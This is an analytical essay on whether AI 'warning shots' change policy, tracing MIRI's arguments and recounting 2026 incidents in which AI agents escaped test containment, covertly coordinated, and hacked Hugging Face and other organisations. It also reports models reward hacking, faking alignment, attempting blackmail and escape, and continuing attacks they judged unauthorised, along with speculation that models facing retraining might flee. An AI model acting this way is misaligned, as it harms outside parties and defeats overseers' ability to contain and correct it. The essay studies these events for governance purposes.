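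However, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe during the project. Three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a product launch that caused no deaths had made them more hopeful about the response. This makes Elmore's rule of strict proportion look too strong, since few of the people who began to take notice can have been nearly as prepared as she was.

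### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI changed its mind in the same period. In 2023 it adopted three objectives. The first was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The second was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, and the third was research. Gretta Duleba put the first objective more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writing that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believed that nothing less would prevent disaster.

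MIRI wrote in its April 2024 newsletter that it made the change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

MIRI, whose leader had argued that governments would fail even after a disaster, was now asking them for the most ambitious agreement anyone had proposed. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because MIRI was now trying to persuade governments to coordinate without waiting for a disaster. MIRI's first reason also doesn't depend on a better opinion of governments. If the technical route looks hopeless, a treaty may be the best chance left, even if it is unlikely.

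The second reason is harder to fit with the 2022 post. If the failure on gain-of-function research showed that governments could not coordinate on AI, it did so whether the pressure came from a disaster or from campaigners. Soares had also put the burden of proof on anyone who expected the voices of reason to become much more effective, and by 2024 that burden had fallen on MIRI. The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 is some evidence that more people would listen, but not that governments would carry out a halt competently.

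### The 2025 version of the argument

Soares and Yudkowsky made the public case for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they returned to the subject of the 2022 post and answered the title question with "maybe".

They think many warnings have already come. AI systems have cheated on coding problems, pretended to be aligned, and tried in laboratory tests to blackmail their operators or escape from their servers. They recall people arguing around 2010 that everyone would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When it happened, people mostly ignored it, because the attempts were rare and took place in contrived tests, and perhaps the model was only playing a role. They expect later attempts to get less attention even as they gradually become more competent. Gwern made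 the same argument, to which they add another year of examples.

AI companies could draw the wrong lesson even from a clear disaster. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity would not survive a hostile superintelligence, so any disaster that leaves survivors will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, a company might say that the danger lay in the wrong people having AI, and that it must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the company might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

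The supplement also covers whether developers would learn from an accident, a possibility that the 2022 post had left out and that Hubinger and Shah had thought more promising. A commenter on Elmore's essay had argued that accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them, as investigators study plane crashes. Soares and Yudkowsky agree that this works in aviation, and describe how NASA traced the fatal 1967 Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes and went on to reach the Moon. NASA could do this because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They argue that when a model misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the cause this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

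Their main change from 2022 is to allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in governments around the world were ready to use it. They still call it a fantasy that a big enough shock would bring the world to its senses. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some members of the American government already wanted to topple its regime, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

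lc had cited the same war in 2022. It does show that a shock can produce drastic action on a plan that already exists, even when the plan doesn't fit the event. It also shows how little the shock does to improve the plan. And the people who wanted to invade Iraq already held power in the country that would do most of the invading. Supporters of a worldwide halt would need allies of that kind in several rival governments at once.

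COVID is still the supplement's main example of failure, but Soares and Yudkowsky now try to answer an objection that the 2022 post ignored. They take no position on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. They argue that even a remote chance that risky research had just killed millions should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments, since the benefits have been negligible. This is a strong argument about what governments should have done, but it doesn't settle what officials who believed in a natural origin would have concluded from the pandemic, which was Schimpf's point in 2022.

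### What happened to gain-of-function research

By 2025 the American record no longer matched Soares's "approximately nothing", though the best example of a quick response predates COVID. In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of safety failures, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax. That October the government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The failures killed nobody, but the laboratories were clearly to blame, which fits lc's view that a clear culprit matters more than the number of deaths. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals.

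In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order ended federal funding for such work in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and told agencies to suspend the work they funded in the United States at least until the White House had written a new policy. Trump's administration publicly blamed COVID on a laboratory leak, so the pandemic very probably helped bring about the order. Roko had predicted in 2022 that governments would act if they had strong evidence of a leak. The administration was convinced there had been one and acted although the evidence was unsettled.

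This weakens Soares's second premise, that people tried to use COVID to get better policy and achieved next to nothing. He was writing less than three years into a process that one of his critics estimates normally takes six to ten. But Soares had in mind a global ban, and the order controls only federal money. It does not ban privately funded research, and a later president can revoke it. Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge in a note that the United States seems inclined to stop paying for the research, but they find little or no international coordination and say that, as of August 2025, the work continued "largely unfettered" worldwide. They suspect the issue may even have become harder to deal with because it is now more partisan.

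The premise therefore holds up well for the world as a whole, though badly for one country. The global case matters more for AI, because a halt in one country would leave the others free to continue. Five years is also a long time to wait for a first response if AI is improving quickly.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

A LessWrong post from 2026, which starts from MIRI's view that the world needs an immediate halt, tries to work out in advance which events might help to bring one about. It lists eight conditions:

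- The event is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
- It is visceral, so that it makes an impression.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- It surprises them enough to make them re-examine what they believe.
- They attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It turns them against further AI development.
- A well-formed policy is ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

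The post sets the last condition aside when it compares events, because readiness depends on campaigners and not on the kind of disaster.

A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and surprising, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Its origin might stay in dispute, as with COVID, and the pathogen might carry no trace of AI's role in its design. The company whose model helped might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. People would also be using AI to develop treatments, so the pandemic could become a reason to build more AI. A society struggling with mass illness might have no attention to spare for AI policy while the companies carried on.

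Military uses pose the same difficulty. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would shock people, but armies and police forces have introduced such machines gradually, and the public might blame the manufacturer or the police. Ukraine's general staff says robots have cut Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%. People who hear that are more likely to want robots for their own army than to want AI stopped. A government that sees a rival's drones win easily has a similar incentive.

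The post compares two earlier cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which impressed security experts but drew little attention from anyone else. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and did no physical damage. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Disruption to daily life evidently affects the public reaction more than technical skill does. But people have expected AI-assisted attacks for years, and AI companies can reply that defenders need AI too.

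The post concludes that no warning shot may well get an appropriate response. Its conditions are plausible, but they come from reasoning about possible events, not from systematically comparing past shocks that did and didn't change policy. The condition about turning people against AI adds the most to Soares's argument. Each of these disasters would give somebody a reason to want more AI, whereas a plague would give people much less reason to want more gain-of-function research. In all three cases, though, people are using AI for their own purposes. The post leaves for later work the case of an AI system that escapes from its developer, which would be much harder to blame on a human enemy.

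### The case for preparing

The EA Forum post on preparing for a warning shot, also from 2026, gives several reasons to expect that kind of event. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training might risk a clumsy escape. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so a model could overestimate its chances of escaping. If progress is slow or uneven, there will be more time for such failures. The post admits that a model might instead try to pass its goals on to its successors, which would produce no visible warning.

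On politics, the post starts from the fact that governments are bad at acting on dangers they have not yet seen, which Soares had treated as a reason for pessimism. A visible failure is easier for them to act on because it has already happened. They may still respond badly, but the post treats this uncertainty as a reason to work on the problem. Preparation would make no difference if a good or bad response were certain, but when either could happen, a modest effort beforehand might change the outcome.

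The argument also depends on preparation pushing in the right direction. Bensinger had warned in 2022 that an accident could lead governments to adopt bad rules and keep them, and people with bad plans can prepare too. But Soares and Yudkowsky had by then also moved from expecting failure to urging preparation, so little disagreement remained on this point.

The post suggests deciding before an event how to respond, while panic and self-interest have less influence. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects that much more significant action on AI may eventually be warranted if there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". If he and others in his position said beforehand what evidence they would accept, they would find it harder to explain the evidence away when it came.

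## The incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI models escaped from their developer, OpenAI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the post on the eight conditions, had set aside only this kind of event.

### Four disclosures in just over two weeks

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July but could not tell who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later. On 21 July, the company admitted its models were responsible. One of its teams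 had seen an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, reach the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled the first security problems in early July did not recognise the scale of the activity.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the intruders over one weekend. Ajeya Cotra took part in an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to message one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already work out the answers to the test, which Cotra had assumed they were after. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the automatic scorer, because they believed it would reject answers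 obtained by cheating. OpenAI adds that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Because of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests, more than 141,000 runs. It reported on 30 July that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet.

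The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed odd data transfers on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to institute figures quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent invented several identities while trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that the institute knew of no real-world harm. Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August.

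### One event, several lessons

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Soares had used the same words a month earlier, when he told the Associated Press that people should take it as "a warning shot to not make them smarter", and that this would probably require countries to work together (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). OpenAI concluded that it had to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities, slowing down "when needed", while Soares saw the growing abilities themselves as the problem.

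Soares also sounded more hopeful than in 2022, when he had written as though COVID had already shown that a warning shot wouldn't wake governments up. He thought talks with China were less outlandish than they would have seemed a year earlier, and said a lot can change once national security officials notice a serious threat. "Will this wake them up? Hopefully. I'm not sure," he said, adding that if it didn't, the next incident might.

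Many people offered explanations of the incident that implied a much smaller response than Soares wanted. One was that containment had failed. OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards, and it later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The monitoring system it has since added would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. David Spies, a commentator, blamed the test, which failed models for using an unintended solution without telling them which one was intended. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the incident could not show that such training fails. He worried that people concerned about AI would claim too much and look foolish later.

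These explanations suggest repairs that would not affect the race to build better models. They are probably right but incomplete. OpenAI's own investigation also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Some agents had noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also feared that later models would hide their behaviour too well for anyone to get such a clear warning again.

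John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, suspected that the announcement suited OpenAI. The company was preparing to sell shares, and he said investors took its stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. Scott Alexander disputed this marketing theory in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He pointed out that OpenAI had paused training, and argued that a company was unlikely to invent an incident that made it do that. He was also impatient with people who found the small amount of damage reassuring. He compared this to knowing that a hurricane has arrived but judging its strength by the light rain from its first cloud.

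Some companies saw the incident as a reason to want more AI. Hugging Face had asked leading American models to help it investigate, but they refused because the request looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Soares and Yudkowsky had predicted in 2025 that companies would react to a disaster by hurrying to build better defences, and in this case companies reacted that way to a break-in that caused no casualties.

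*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) asks why the July incidents drew attention when earlier ones had not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Hardly anyone in AI policy reacted. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, but only deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July incidents made a better story, and that people listened because the companies themselves insisted that the events mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a human criminal directed the Mexican attack, which gave people someone to blame. But if the essay is even partly right, the amount of harm matters less than most people in the 2022 debate assumed, and AI companies have a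 lot of influence over which events become warnings. Csernatoni (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, that the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

### Companies and their staff

By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and, slightly later, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not among the early signatories, though his company's Twitter account appeared to endorse the letter.

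The letter asks for the means to slow down together at some later point, not for anyone to stop. Alexander still called it a major landmark, partly because everyone at these companies now knew that their executives approved of talking about a slowdown. In that respect the letter worked like Yudkowsky's fire alarm. Alexander reported that it made Kokotajlo, who had held out only slight hope for governments in 2022, significantly more optimistic. He summarised Soares's statement on the letter as "too little, too late" and urged Soares to accept the letter as a win.

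OpenAI also slowed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These are substantial measures, but OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so it might have done some of this without any warning shot.

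According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability, and it was preparing stronger safeguards so that it could release the model. On 20 September another research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused again. This time the kill switch had failed too, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Eight days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

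The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the arrangements that replaced it. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

AI companies kept releasing new models throughout. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

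### Governments

Some of what governments did in the second half of 2026 was already under way before the incident. In June, a month earlier, President Trump had signed an order letting the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. This review is voluntary, and the government had not published the details by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 2 August the European Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers under the AI Act, which the EU had adopted in 2024. The talks between the United States and China are also hard to attribute to the incident, because Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, already expected them to begin in September when he commented on the employees' letter.

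The clearest direct responses came on 3 August, when the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

After that, American policy moved back and forth. On 14 September Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust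 regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

By October, Congress was considering an AI safety bill, and Anthropic was circulating another. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

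Voters might have accepted more. In October the polling organisation AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). One poll taken after the incidents can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. People can also agree that AI is moving too fast without making it a priority, and voters did not make pandemic preparedness a priority in 2021.

The incidents had more visible effects internationally, though mostly on plans. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

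On 4 December Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of tests and hacked other systems. The investigations would be a direct consequence of these incidents, made possible by a law the EU already had in place. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers doubt the law covers this kind of testing, because it exempts research.

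Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham indicated that the agreement should come before a British AI law.

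In late September the technology writer Michael Parekh wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) that governments had so far responded mostly by "debating, drafting and waiting". Two months later this was still close to the truth. Even a modest step like reporting was unsettled. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to disclose after their models got loose, although governments were demanding a change.

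### The predictions of 2022

The incidents fit fairly well with Hubinger and Shah's expectation that a warning would influence AI companies more than governments. OpenAI stopped important training within weeks, at its own expense, when no law required it to. But that is one company, and its pauses were short. Larsen had expected a warning shot to make OpenAI shift most of its resources to alignment, and nothing it has announced comes close to that. Traders on a prediction market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, at one point gave an 18% chance that a single event would make more than two major AI labs turn sharply towards alignment. OpenAI fits that description better than any of its competitors, but one lab would not meet the market's condition.

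The people inside the companies who took the warning most seriously concluded that they could do little about it alone. Alexander, who shares their view, estimates that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%. The employees' letter therefore appeals to Washington. OpenAI has also urged governments to act, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through joint action by the labs and government measures that change their incentives. If they are right, the decision returns to the institutions that Soares distrusted, and it matters less than it seemed in 2022 that companies are the better audience.

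Those institutions had not produced adequate coordination by early December, even by standards well below MIRI's proposed halt. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has sorted possible responses into several plans, which Alexander summarises. In Plan A, the leading countries agree to slow down together and check on each other. In the much weaker Plan C, a single leading company uses a lead of one to six months to pause and work on alignment. OpenAI's pauses were shorter than that. The employees' letter and the American talks with China could be early steps towards Plan A, which is why Kokotajlo and Alexander were encouraged, but nobody has yet agreed to slow down.

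Alexander is hopeful about the episode. He has come to accept that most people won't believe in an obvious problem until it happens. He finds this depressing, but it also means that they start paying attention then, and he expects a few more such chances before a superintelligence arrives that would take care not to give any warning. Cotra is less confident that there will be another chance as good as this one.

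Nobody died in these incidents, so they are a weaker test than COVID of what governments would do after a disaster. lc's prediction of a near-shutdown assumed millions of deaths and a company to blame, so the 2026 incidents don't test it directly. Five months is also a short time to pass a law. But governments can sometimes act without deaths or new laws, as the US government did when it paused gain-of-function funding after laboratory accidents in 2014. The 2026 incidents were also laboratory accidents, and the laboratories responsible were publicly known.

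The main difference is that the government was paying for the research in 2014 and could stop funding it. To stop AI research, it would have to order some of the country's most valuable companies to give up work they expect to be very profitable. This difference fits Soares's point about the money in AI better than his assumption that governments are generally incompetent.
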